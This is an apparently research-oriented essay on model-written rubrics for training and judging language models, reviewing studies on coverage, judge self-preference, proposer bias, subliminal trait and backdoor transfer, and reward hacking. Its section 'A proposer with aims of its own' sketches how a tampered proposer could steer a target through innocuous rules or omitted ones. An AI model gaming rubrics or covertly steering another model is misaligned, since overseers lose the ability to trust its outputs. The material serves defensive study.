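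There are reasons to doubt that the gap is closed. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench partly from HelpSteer3, so although Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test, the two sets may still share raters and patterns of preference. On three general benchmarks, the rules made almost no difference to the same judge, which averaged 87.2 per cent with them and 87.0 per cent without any rubric. The system scored 81.5 per cent on RubricBench with just one rule per prompt, which is surprisingly high for pairs chosen to be hard. Its published counts are also odd, because rules about science were selected only twice although nearly a quarter of the pairs are about science or mathematics. The result needs repeating on pairs from an unrelated source. Even if it holds, the proposer needed tens of thousands of human choices to achieve it.

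The stronger model may also write a good rule that is then dropped when the list is shortened. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote criteria for judging legal and business reports, such as a memo on whether to sign a contract with a supplier. It searched the documents in several ways, including clause by clause and company by company. On four test tasks, it produced between 336 and 478 criteria per task, which covered 87.6 per cent of those written by senior professionals. Because a reviewer can't use 400 criteria, the system kept the 60 it ranked highest, and coverage fell to 34.9 per cent. A selection of the same size made with the experts' list in view could have kept the full 87.6 per cent.

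The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so a rare but important point ended up near the bottom. A less crude method might do much better, but asking a model to prune the list made the overall match with the experts worse. The same type of model decided which criteria matched, and no human checked its decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Searching the documents in a new way raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5. That small gain fits the finding on RubricBench that sampling more rubrics adds little new.

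### What goes missing, and what could restore it

Model-written rules sometimes omit needs that the user never states. A walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. SVR also had no general rule for whether an answer does the task at all. When one user asked for a Chinese self-introduction to be polished, SVR ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the polished text, because its rules rewarded clear bullet points and coherence. The human rubric required a revised self-introduction. Better evidence can fix much of this, since a proposer shown a good answer beside a neat but useless one can use the contrast to write the missing rule.

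Model-written rules can also miss when the target should refuse or ask a question. A proposer writing a rubric for a prompt tends to write criteria for carrying the prompt out, which is how "all cases" became a requirement. Examples help here too, if the developer collects the right ones. HelpSteer3 contains few pairs about refusing, and only 33 of SVR's 1,024 rules were about safety. SVR scored 83.8 per cent on the safety pairs, compared with 92.5 for human rubrics. It also had no rule for asking about unclear prompts, and when a user pasted in 29 unlabelled numbers, it rated a confident calculation above a question. Rules about refusing and asking are few and apply widely, so a person could write them and add them to every rubric. The developer could also have the proposer decide, before it writes any criteria, whether the target should answer, ask or refuse.

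Evidence is less help in setting priorities among rules. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, point out that a list of criteria often doesn't determine a winner. Suppose answer A asks for the missing interest rate, while answer B gives example payments at 5 and 7 per cent. A rubric has two criteria, "asks for the missing rate" and "gives the user a figure to plan with", with weights that add up to 1. A meets only the first criterion and B only the second, so A wins by 0.4 if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and B wins by 0.4 if they are reversed. If the developer hasn't set the weights, the rubric determines a winner only if the same answer wins under every set of weights the developer would allow.

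Model judges tend to pick a winner even when the rubric gives them no basis for one. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, the exact results for two answers on five criteria. The instructions told the models to name no winner if each answer was better on something, and not to decide by counting criteria. The models still named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 such cases. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and it was always the answer that won on more criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't settle a trade-off if nobody has said which criterion matters more. In 29.8 per cent of 400 judgments where the rubric left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating the priority it had assumed.

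Human rubrics have this fault as well. In one RubricBench case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete, ready-to-use code that was an essential requirement, but still chose it for its better explanation. The human criteria had no weights to prevent that. SVR's weights show that what people usually prioritize can be inferred from many of their choices. Where people disagree about priorities, as they might over the tobacco company's business plan, someone has to decide, because more data would measure the disagreement without resolving it.

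Local and expert knowledge is often the easiest to add because it is already written down. Karkehabadi and colleagues examined 30 points that their system missed on one development task. In about 40 per cent, a specific name or number from the documents was missing, and 20 per cent needed knowledge from outside the documents. A proposer can't work out a lender's fee policy from the small model's answers, but it can read the policy. For medical questions, Dhole and Agichtein found that showing a model similar expert rubrics brought its criteria closer to the experts' than training it on such rubrics did.

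The developer can test the rubric to look for points that neither the documents nor past rubrics mention. Rubricon, the system from Tkachenko and colleagues, has a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion. A second model, which is given the prompt and the answer but not the rubric, lists what the answer is missing, and the system turns the relevant gaps into criteria. This method can't find gaps that take knowledge the second model lacks.

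Some qualities don't fit a yes-or-no test. For a prompt about writing a light novel, the human rubric's verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast item, while people had preferred the answer with the more coherent story. Asking the judge for one overall mark may capture more of these qualities than adding ten criteria. SVR and the human rubrics both failed on 42 of the 1,147 pairs, and Sun and colleagues attributed 18 of these to taste. No rubric can match everyone's preferences when tastes differ.

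The human rubrics were far from complete. They picked the right answer in 155 pairs that SVR got wrong, but SVR picked the right answer in 152 pairs that the human rubrics got wrong. In one of those 152, a user wanted a short, polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favoured a long reply that added unrequested material about language practice. At least one of the two methods was right in 96 per cent of all pairs, so a developer with both kinds of rules would benefit from checking the cases where they disagree.

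### Flaws a model detects but doesn't state

A proposer might leave a rule out even though it can tell that an answer is bad. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested for this with models trained to summarise texts, decide whether a summary had a flaw, and write critiques. When a summary contained a deliberate, hidden mistake, people found it 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques.

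To compare the flaws a model detects with the flaws it states, the researchers had it write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how serious the stated flaws were, and the answer with less serious flaws was chosen. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something that it leaves out of its critiques.

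For summaries and a type of logic puzzle, the model picked better answers when it judged them directly than when it relied on its written criticisms. The opposite was true for addition and a reading test, so the gap depends on the task. For summaries, the gap didn't shrink as the models grew. But some of it may not come from unspoken criticism. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise an annotator's style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have mistakes, which would help it choose without knowing what was wrong.

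Those models are long out of date, and the newer evidence is indirect. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 which found that models' internal states can encode facts the models don't reliably state. That work concerns facts rather than flaws, and the three general benchmarks on which SVR made almost no difference offer a closer comparison. On those, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 per cent when it chose the better answer directly, but 78.5 per cent when it first wrote a rubric and judged by that. Its rules apparently left out something that guided its direct choices, or gave it too little weight.

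To find missing rules, a developer can have the stronger model pick the better answer in each of several pairs twice, first without the rules it wrote and then by following them. If it chose correctly only the first time, the developer can show it the pair and ask what the rules missed. This method won't find flaws that the stronger model can't detect at all.

### Why no list of rules is complete

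Even a perfect model couldn't write rules that remove the need for judgment. Take the rule "ask for any missing figure". If a user asks about monthly loan payments without giving a credit score, which a lender would want to know, someone has to judge whether the score counts as a missing figure. The developer could add "ask only for figures that would change the answer substantially", but then someone has to decide what is substantial. A third rule could define "substantially", but it would need interpreting too.

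Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules for applying rules would also take judgment to apply, so more rules can't replace judgment. Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* that almost any action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation. He thought training and shared custom settle how people follow the rule in practice. Fine-tuning a model on answers that follow a rule works similarly, because the examples show how to apply the rule where its wording leaves that open.

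Pan and colleagues' results show how much interpretation can matter. They used a set of ratings in which several people had scored the same answers on separate criteria and also chosen an overall winner. Their rule named a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of comparisons when it used that person's own scores, and in 28.8 per cent when it used the average of other people's scores. The rule and criteria were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how people read the criteria.

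The usual reply is that rules don't have to settle every case. They only have to work better than what a developer would otherwise use. A judge without a rubric also applies standards, but nobody can read or correct them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law*: a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, and doubts about whether it covers a toy car don't make it useless. On RubricBench, human rubrics raised every judge's accuracy by at least 25 points over no rubric, even though those rubrics missed things and left priorities open.

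The reply is a good defence of rules that people have written or tested carefully, but it doesn't automatically cover rules that a model writes from a prompt. Sun and colleagues found that five judges averaged 57.3 per cent on RubricBench with such rules and 57.4 per cent with no rules. On the general benchmarks, the rules made the judges worse.

How many comparisons a developer tries to settle with the rules also matters. In another collection of human ratings, Pan and colleagues allowed a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion, and these verdicts differed from the person's own choice 0.9 per cent of the time. They then added some explicit priorities, which settled another 2.5 per cent of the comparisons, with an error rate of 3.9 per cent on those. A developer can accept that error rate, or let the judge return "undecided" and send those answers to a person.

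## How the proposer's biases reach the target model

ITERALIGN draws its rules from the target's own failures, and Chen and colleagues write that this "ensures that ITERALIGN is not influenced by biases of the constitution proposer". Their experiments can't support the claim, because GPT-4 wrote the rules in every run. To test it, they would need to give the same failures to a second proposer and compare the two sets of rules.

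Using data restricts what a proposer is likely to write about, but models still made every decision between the failed answer and the rule. GPT-3.5-turbo labeled answers as failures, and GPT-4 described what they had in common and proposed how to prevent them. Suppose two proposers read the reply of $1,169. One groups it with other answers that guess a figure and writes "Ask for any missing figure". The other groups it with answers that lack a warning and writes "Tell users to consult a financial adviser". These rules come from the same data but would produce very different models.

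A proposer's bias can reach the target model through the failures the proposer detects, the content of its rules, or their wording and weights. A judge may add its own bias when it applies the rules. Any text the proposer writes for training can also pass the proposer's bias to the target.

### Values and facts in the rules

A proposer can write a rule that suits one culture but not another. "Ask for the missing interest rate" works for most borrowers, but some Muslim buyers use contracts with no interest rate, in which a bank buys the house and resells it to them at an agreed markup. A proposer that associates home loans with interest might never think of this exception, and it won't show up in the failed answers unless someone asked about such a contract.

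*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a study with American and Indian annotators in which models defaulted to generic labels and didn't favour either culture. If proposers behave the same way, their rules may be more likely to leave out local exceptions than to favour one culture.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that studies often find a left-liberal lean in models' answers, but that the phrasing and language of the questions affect the result. Those studies mostly gave models tests of political opinion. Nobody seems to have measured whether the same lean appears in rules that models write.

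A developer could test a proposer for bias with a method from *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares a model's answers to two versions of a scenario that name different countries. A refusal counts as unequal treatment only if the model refuses for one country and not the other. Claude Opus 4.5, which came from a model family that wasn't being tested, judged the answers, and two people rated 50 of the pairs without seeing its scores. The developer could show the proposer the same failed answer about a party's tax plan twice, changing only the party, and check whether it writes the same rule both times.

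Factual errors can also become rules, as with the criterion that required an explanation of "immulcifiers". Perhaps more often, the rule is true but allows a false statement. In one example from *RubricArmor*, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the right capital, so an answer that adds a false claim still gets full marks. Another rubric requires a definition of convergence without giving one, so a wrong definition passes.

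*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) used a model to sort cases in which an answer built to exploit a generated rubric had beaten an honest one. In 33 per cent of them, the exploiting answer met the criteria but also contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion covered. Some of the proposer's criteria penalized errors, but only those it had anticipated. In another 17 per cent of cases, the sorting model judged that the honest answer wasn't actually better. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also found generated rubrics that rewarded answers contradicting the evidence over honest ones, though some of its labels may be wrong.

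Automatic checks on a rubric's format don't catch these errors. The checks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* confirm that each criterion appears exactly once and that every weight is positive, but they don't test whether the rubric's content is true.

### Length and format

Rules can favour long answers without mentioning length. Many criteria reward an answer for including something, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that rewarded including something, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that rewarded leaving something out. The paper notes that this is a correlation, and that longer answers also make more claims, each of which could be wrong.

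The judge may have no preference for length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six judges grade answers from two families of models, one of which wrote 2.3 times as much as the other. Their average scores were nearly identical, 0.868 for the wordier family and 0.875 for the other. Within a single question, longer answers did score higher, because they covered more of the criteria.

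Judges without a rubric differ in whether they favour long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score answers, on school mathematics problems. The older DeBERTa model picked the correct answer 83.7 per cent of the time when that answer was the long one and 49.5 per cent when it was the short one. The other four did better when the correct answer was short. Replacing the judge may therefore do little to shorten the target model's answers if the rules still call for more material. Adding criteria for what to leave out would probably help more.

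Rules can carry format preferences in the same way. Five judges from several model families used the rules that Sun and colleagues learned from human choices, and they picked the better answer 80.6 per cent of the time on average. The rules' useful content therefore survived a change of judge, and their bias towards neat bullet points presumably did too.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which safety judges' verdicts drifted after minor changes to a rubric's wording, even though the behaviour being judged was the same. It also cites findings that the order of the criteria affects scores.

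### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge may apply the rules more leniently to its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with 12 models that both wrote and judged answers. They started with criteria that a program could check, so they knew which answers had failed. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

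If a judge passes 6 per cent of its own failed outputs and 4 per cent of those from other model families, its ratio is 1.5. On programming problems, where the judge had to say whether code would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, while the two Claude models' ratios were about 1.7 and 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

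Self-preference also appeared on HealthBench's medical criteria, where the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the standard. It changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria that penalise bad behaviour were especially vulnerable. But Llama 4 Maverick judged its own outputs more harshly than those of other models, with a ratio of 0.71. A panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference on the simple instructions without eliminating it.

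*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight judges ranking medical answers strongly favored their own, placing them 1.22 positions closer to the top than other judges did. For answers from their own model family, the difference was 1.27 positions, although this figure includes their own answers. Removing the judges' five-criterion rubric changed the difference for their own answers only from 1.22 to 1.26.

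Other researchers disagree about how general this self-preference is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study it cites attributes most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks to their own answers being correct. The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is somewhat firmer, since a third study found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points for related models even when judges never saw their own work. A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a judge from a different family than both the proposer and the target.

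### Traits that pass through unrelated text

If the proposer also writes text for the target to train on, such as revised answers, the target can pick up traits that nobody reading the text would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing more than numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a student, which was a copy of the same model without the owl prompt. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on misbehaviour in the same way. The effect appeared mostly when teacher and student shared a base model.

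Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used ordinary sentences, which are closer to what a proposer writes. They prompted a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal. Another copy trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral copy's paraphrases. For other animals, the increase was 11 points for eagles and two to three for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls. When the paraphrased sentences were insults about dolphins, the increase for dolphins was still 18 points.

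*Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred two more worrying traits: a backdoor (behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and a tendency to cheat when acting as an agent, though success depended heavily on the set-up. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may miss the effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher prompted to love emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

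### The dispute over its cause and reach

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a steering vector, a list of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The animal prompt acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

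Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change the model in. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. After training at one rank on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers under the system prompt from training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt. The figure before training was 9 per cent.

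The LoRA explanation held only until November, when Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Nief and colleagues had compared ranks at a single learning rate. When Feng's group tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) had already achieved strong transfer with full fine-tuning by giving the teacher its bias through a steering vector.

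The effect does not require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce with little data, and many developers train small models this way. Transfer between different base models remains weak when the data are only numbers. It works better with answers to ordinary instructions, but Feng and colleagues note that people and models can often find subtle traces of the trait in those answers.

ITERALIGN gave GPT-4's biases little opportunity to reach the target models, because the targets wrote their own revisions and didn't share a base model with GPT-4. The risk is greater when the stronger model writes the training answers and comes from the same family as the target. A related proposer may write rules the target understands better, which is a reason to use its rules but doesn't justify training the target on its answers.

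### Can readable rules carry a hidden trait?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a proposer's biases can reach the target through rules alone. Such a test would train a target to follow readable rules written by a biased proposer, keep the proposer's other text out of training, and check whether the target picks up a trait that the rules don't mention. The closest experiments removed the teacher model's text but kept its preferences or scores.

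In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number lists for each prompt. They calculated how much more probable each list was for a second copy that had been given a prompt about loving cats. They then trained the first copy to prefer the list with the largest increase over the one with the smallest. The first copy's preference for cats rose after this training and fell when they reversed the labels. The results were less consistent for other animals.

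Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's scores alone can pass its preferences to a student model. The students, which had 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a favourite animal scored what they wrote. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the student's preferences clearly moved towards the judge's animal. Judges prompted to like harsh or rude answers also changed how some students described their own manner, but the choices implied by the students' probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. No experiment showed clear transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

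In both studies, the labels and scores came from the probability the judge gave to the student's whole text, which reflects far more incidental detail than a yes-or-no verdict on "asks for the missing rate". Thirty rules of 20 words each total 600 words, while the paraphrase experiment used thousands of training examples, and developers often leave the rules out of the training text. This suggests that short rules carry little hidden information.

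But rules also decide which answers the target learns from, and selection alone can transmit a trait. Feng and colleagues studied a method that selects, from an existing collection of preference pairs, those that best fit the prompt "You really love owls". Students trained on these pairs came to favour owls, even though no owl-loving model had written the pairs. A rubric is a much cruder filter, especially when an unrelated judge applies it, but we don't yet know whether it's crude enough to block such traits.

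### A proposer with aims of its own

A proposer might also steer the target deliberately, either because its training went wrong or because someone tampered with it. Suppose the proposer for the loan model favours one lender, Northbank. A reviewer would delete the rule "Recommend Northbank" but might approve "Prefer lenders that accept online applications", "Prefer lenders with no arrangement fee" and "Name a lender if the user seems unsure". If Northbank is the only lender that fits, these rules together have the same effect as "Recommend Northbank". Reading them beside the answers they changed would reveal the pattern, as long as the test questions include some from unsure users.

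Missing rules are harder to catch than biased ones. A proposer biased toward letting the target guess interest rates could omit a rule against it and write good rules about everything else, and the reviewer would find nothing to object to. If an unrelated proposer also wrote rules from the same failures, the reviewer could compare the two sets. People should also choose some of the failures themselves, so that the proposer doesn't control everything the reviewer sees.

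Reading is least reliable for finding biases in training answers that the proposer wrote. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini read number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal and search for prompts that would explain them. It named the animal in none of 20 attempts, while their own method, SALVE, named it in 18. SALVE first finds a set of numbers that, used in place of a system prompt, makes the data as probable as possible. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. In some cases it found the trait in data that had not changed the student model at all. SALVE needs access to the model's internals, so a developer couldn't run it through an ordinary chat interface.

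Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training by prompting it with a named disposition and its opposite, then measuring which way the judge's scores would push the student. In their tests of harshness, rudeness and persuasiveness, the check identified the cases where nothing would transfer. But it only covers dispositions the developer thinks to name, which may not include an untrustworthy model's aim.

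### A swap test with two proposers and two judges

Comparisons that change only the proposer or only the judge can't fully separate their biases. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of generated images and changed the proposer. Gemini's judgements matched people's 75.9 per cent of the time without a rubric, 77.5 per cent with rubrics from the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3 per cent with GPT-5's and 79.2 per cent with its own. The paper argues that shared bias can't be the main reason rubrics help, because Qwen's closed more than half of the gap between using no rubric and using Gemini's own, but they closed slightly less than half (1.6 of 3.3 points). Without a second judge, it's also unclear whether Gemini's rubrics were better or just suited Gemini.

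*ProactBench* (2026) kept the same rubrics and changed the judge. GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 judged the same answers.

A developer can combine the two designs. Proposers A and B, from different model families, write rules from the same failures, and a judge from each family applies both sets. The test material is 400 pairs of loan answers, each with one answer from family A and one from family B. People who don't know the source have rated the two answers in each pair equally good, so a judge has no good reason to favour either family. Each family wrote the longer answer in half the pairs. The figures below are invented:

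| Rules from | Judge from | Family A's answer wins (%) | Longer answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 62 | 68 |
| A | B | 54 | 67 |
| B | A | 50 | 69 |
| B | B | 46 | 68 |

Without bias, every figure would be close to 50. Family A's average win rate across the two judges is 58 per cent under A's rules and 48 per cent under B's, so the proposer's effect is 10 points. Its average across the two sets of rules is 56 per cent with judge A and 50 per cent with judge B, so the judge's effect is 6 points. Changing the judge moves the result by 8 points under A's rules but by only 4 under B's, so judge A seems to favour its family most under its family's rules. A developer who had used family A for both roles would have seen only the 62 per cent figure.

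Comparing proposers requires several sets of rules from each, because the same model writes different rules each time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each programming task and judged the same work five times with each. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric. If scores under proposer A's own rule sets differ by 10 points, a 10-point gap between one set from A and one from B could come from that variation alone. The developer should have each proposer write at least five sets and compare the average scores. Training a copy of the target under each of the four combinations, which takes four runs, would then show which biases survive training.

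The last column of the table shows a bias toward longer answers that swapping proposers or judges can't isolate. The longer answer wins about 68 per cent of the time in every row, so comparing the rows wouldn't reveal the bias. It is detectable only because people had rated the answers equally good.

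## Checking that the rules caused the improvement

A swap test can show whose preferences reached the target model, but not whether the rules improved it. Suppose the loan model's score on its rubric rises from 48 to 84 per cent after training. The rules may not have caused the increase, because other things changed at the same time.

The target probably had extra attempts, because most of these methods have it write several answers or revise its first one, and retries alone can raise a score. If the stronger model wrote any of the training answers, the target may have improved by imitating them, which would make the rules unnecessary. The judge may share the stronger model's biases and reward answers that models in that family favor, whether or not they are better. The target may also have learned to satisfy the checklist without answering any better, for example by adding a line about fees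 to every reply.

Even a meaningless reward can sometimes help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which models improved substantially under spurious rewards. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) tested for this by giving one model random scores between 0 and 1. That model didn't improve, and its performance dropped suddenly after about 200 steps, while a model trained only on scores from rubrics it had proposed for its own reasoning improved steadily. The content of the scores therefore mattered in that experiment. But random scores involve neither a judge nor a checklist, so they can't test whether an improvement came from shared preferences or from a checklist with no useful content.

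### Feedback or a better teacher?

In 2023, developers often fine-tuned open models on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved them with feedback from GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether the feedback helped only because the fine-tuning answers came from a weaker model than GPT-4.

They took their prompts from ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the teacher's answers to 10 per cent of them. They kept this share small because more examples had barely improved Llama 7B. For the other 90 per cent, GPT-4 chose between an answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model, and they then trained the fine-tuned model on these preferences. For comparison, they trained another model on a teacher's answers to all the prompts, without feedback. GPT-4 also evaluated the models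 by comparing their answers on AlpacaEval with those of an older OpenAI model, using the same prompt template as in training.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the initial answers for fine-tuning, feedback from GPT-4 could raise the win rate by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote both the initial answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude wrote the answers, gave the feedback and did the evaluation.

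GPT-4 was both the critic and the evaluator. This should have helped the feedback method, which trains the target on GPT-4's preferences, so it is surprising that the method didn't win. However, GPT-4 may also favor answers that sound like its own, which would help the models trained to copy it. A judge that had no part in the training would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher's answers brings the student close to the teacher's level. Feedback can only favour the better answers among those the student already gives, and few of those are good. The toy problem fits the real experiments only loosely, because one answer in every pair in those experiments came from the teacher.

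The study tested preference labels, and GPT-4 wrote no rules for the target, so written rules could still be useful. But the result shows why a test of rules should include a model trained directly on the proposer's answers.

Later work found that comparing two answers can teach a model something that the better answer alone can't. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of answers all written by weaker models. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the better answer in each pair lowered that average to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The small gain can't come from imitating a stronger model, because no stronger model wrote the answers.

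Their controls are worth borrowing. In one experiment, the target, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After it was trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed (6.1), and when the researchers reversed the preference, it fell to 1.1. The difference between the answers therefore caused the change. The jump to 81.1 also shows that preference training can push a model far past the preferred example. If the loan answers that ask for a rate also tend to be a little shorter, training may make the target terse.

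### Four uses of the same stronger model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares rules with imitation more directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four ways, each using the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model wrote answers for the smaller one to copy, judged answers without any criteria, judged them on four general qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty), or judged them by a checklist for each prompt. Among the benchmarks, IFEval and InFoBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests. The Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval scores for length.

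| What the 72B model did | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Wrote answers to copy | 69.8 | 73.5 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Judged without criteria | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judged on four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judged by checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists beat the judge without criteria on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the written criteria contributed. They beat the four general qualities by about 4 points on each test of detailed instructions, but by only 0.5 on Arena-Hard, and trailed them by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval. Rules written for each prompt seem to have helped mainly when the prompt made detailed demands.

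The comparison wasn't quite equal. The checklist method also used small programs to check features such as letter counts, and its judge scored each checklist item 25 times, while the judge without criteria scored the whole answer 25 times.

Copying lowered every score here, although it did well in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting models. Sharma and colleagues started with pretrained models, while the checklist researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a well-trained assistant. When they started with the pretrained Qwen instead, checklist training scored higher than fine-tuning on example conversations on IFEval (46.2 versus 43.1) but lower on FollowBench (51.7 versus 55.8).

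### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that training can raise a model's rubric score while more than halving its score on physicians' criteria for the main decision. The researchers kept the physicians' criteria out of training. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the rubric and the physicians' criteria, so a difference between judges can't explain the opposite results.

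The researchers also had two models compare answers without seeing any rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94 per cent. When the researchers retrained the models and tested them on 300 prompts, most of the drop in the physicians' score came early. It fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300.

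Exploitation varied by subject. Scores on comparable criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, the two judges without a rubric gave opposite verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in about 1 per cent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90 per cent, so checking with one outside judge may not be enough.

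The researchers traced much of the problem to adding up separate criteria. When they scored related criteria in all-or-nothing groups instead, the reward became:

r_group(x, y) = Σₖ Wₖ · Πⱼ∈ₖ cⱼ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and cⱼ is 1 or 0 as before. In the earlier loan rubric, the answer that guessed a rate and the answer that only asked "What rate has the lender offered?" both scored 0.66. Suppose the developer puts "asks for the missing rate" and "does not invent an offer" in one group (total weight 1.9), and the explanation and the mention of fees in another (1.0). The guess now scores 1.0/2.9 = 0.34, and the question still scores 0.66.

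But the scores depend on the grouping. If the developer pairs asking with explaining, and fees with not inventing an offer, the guess scores 1.2/2.9 = 0.41 and the question scores zero. A developer should therefore test the grouping on a few known good and bad answers before training with it.

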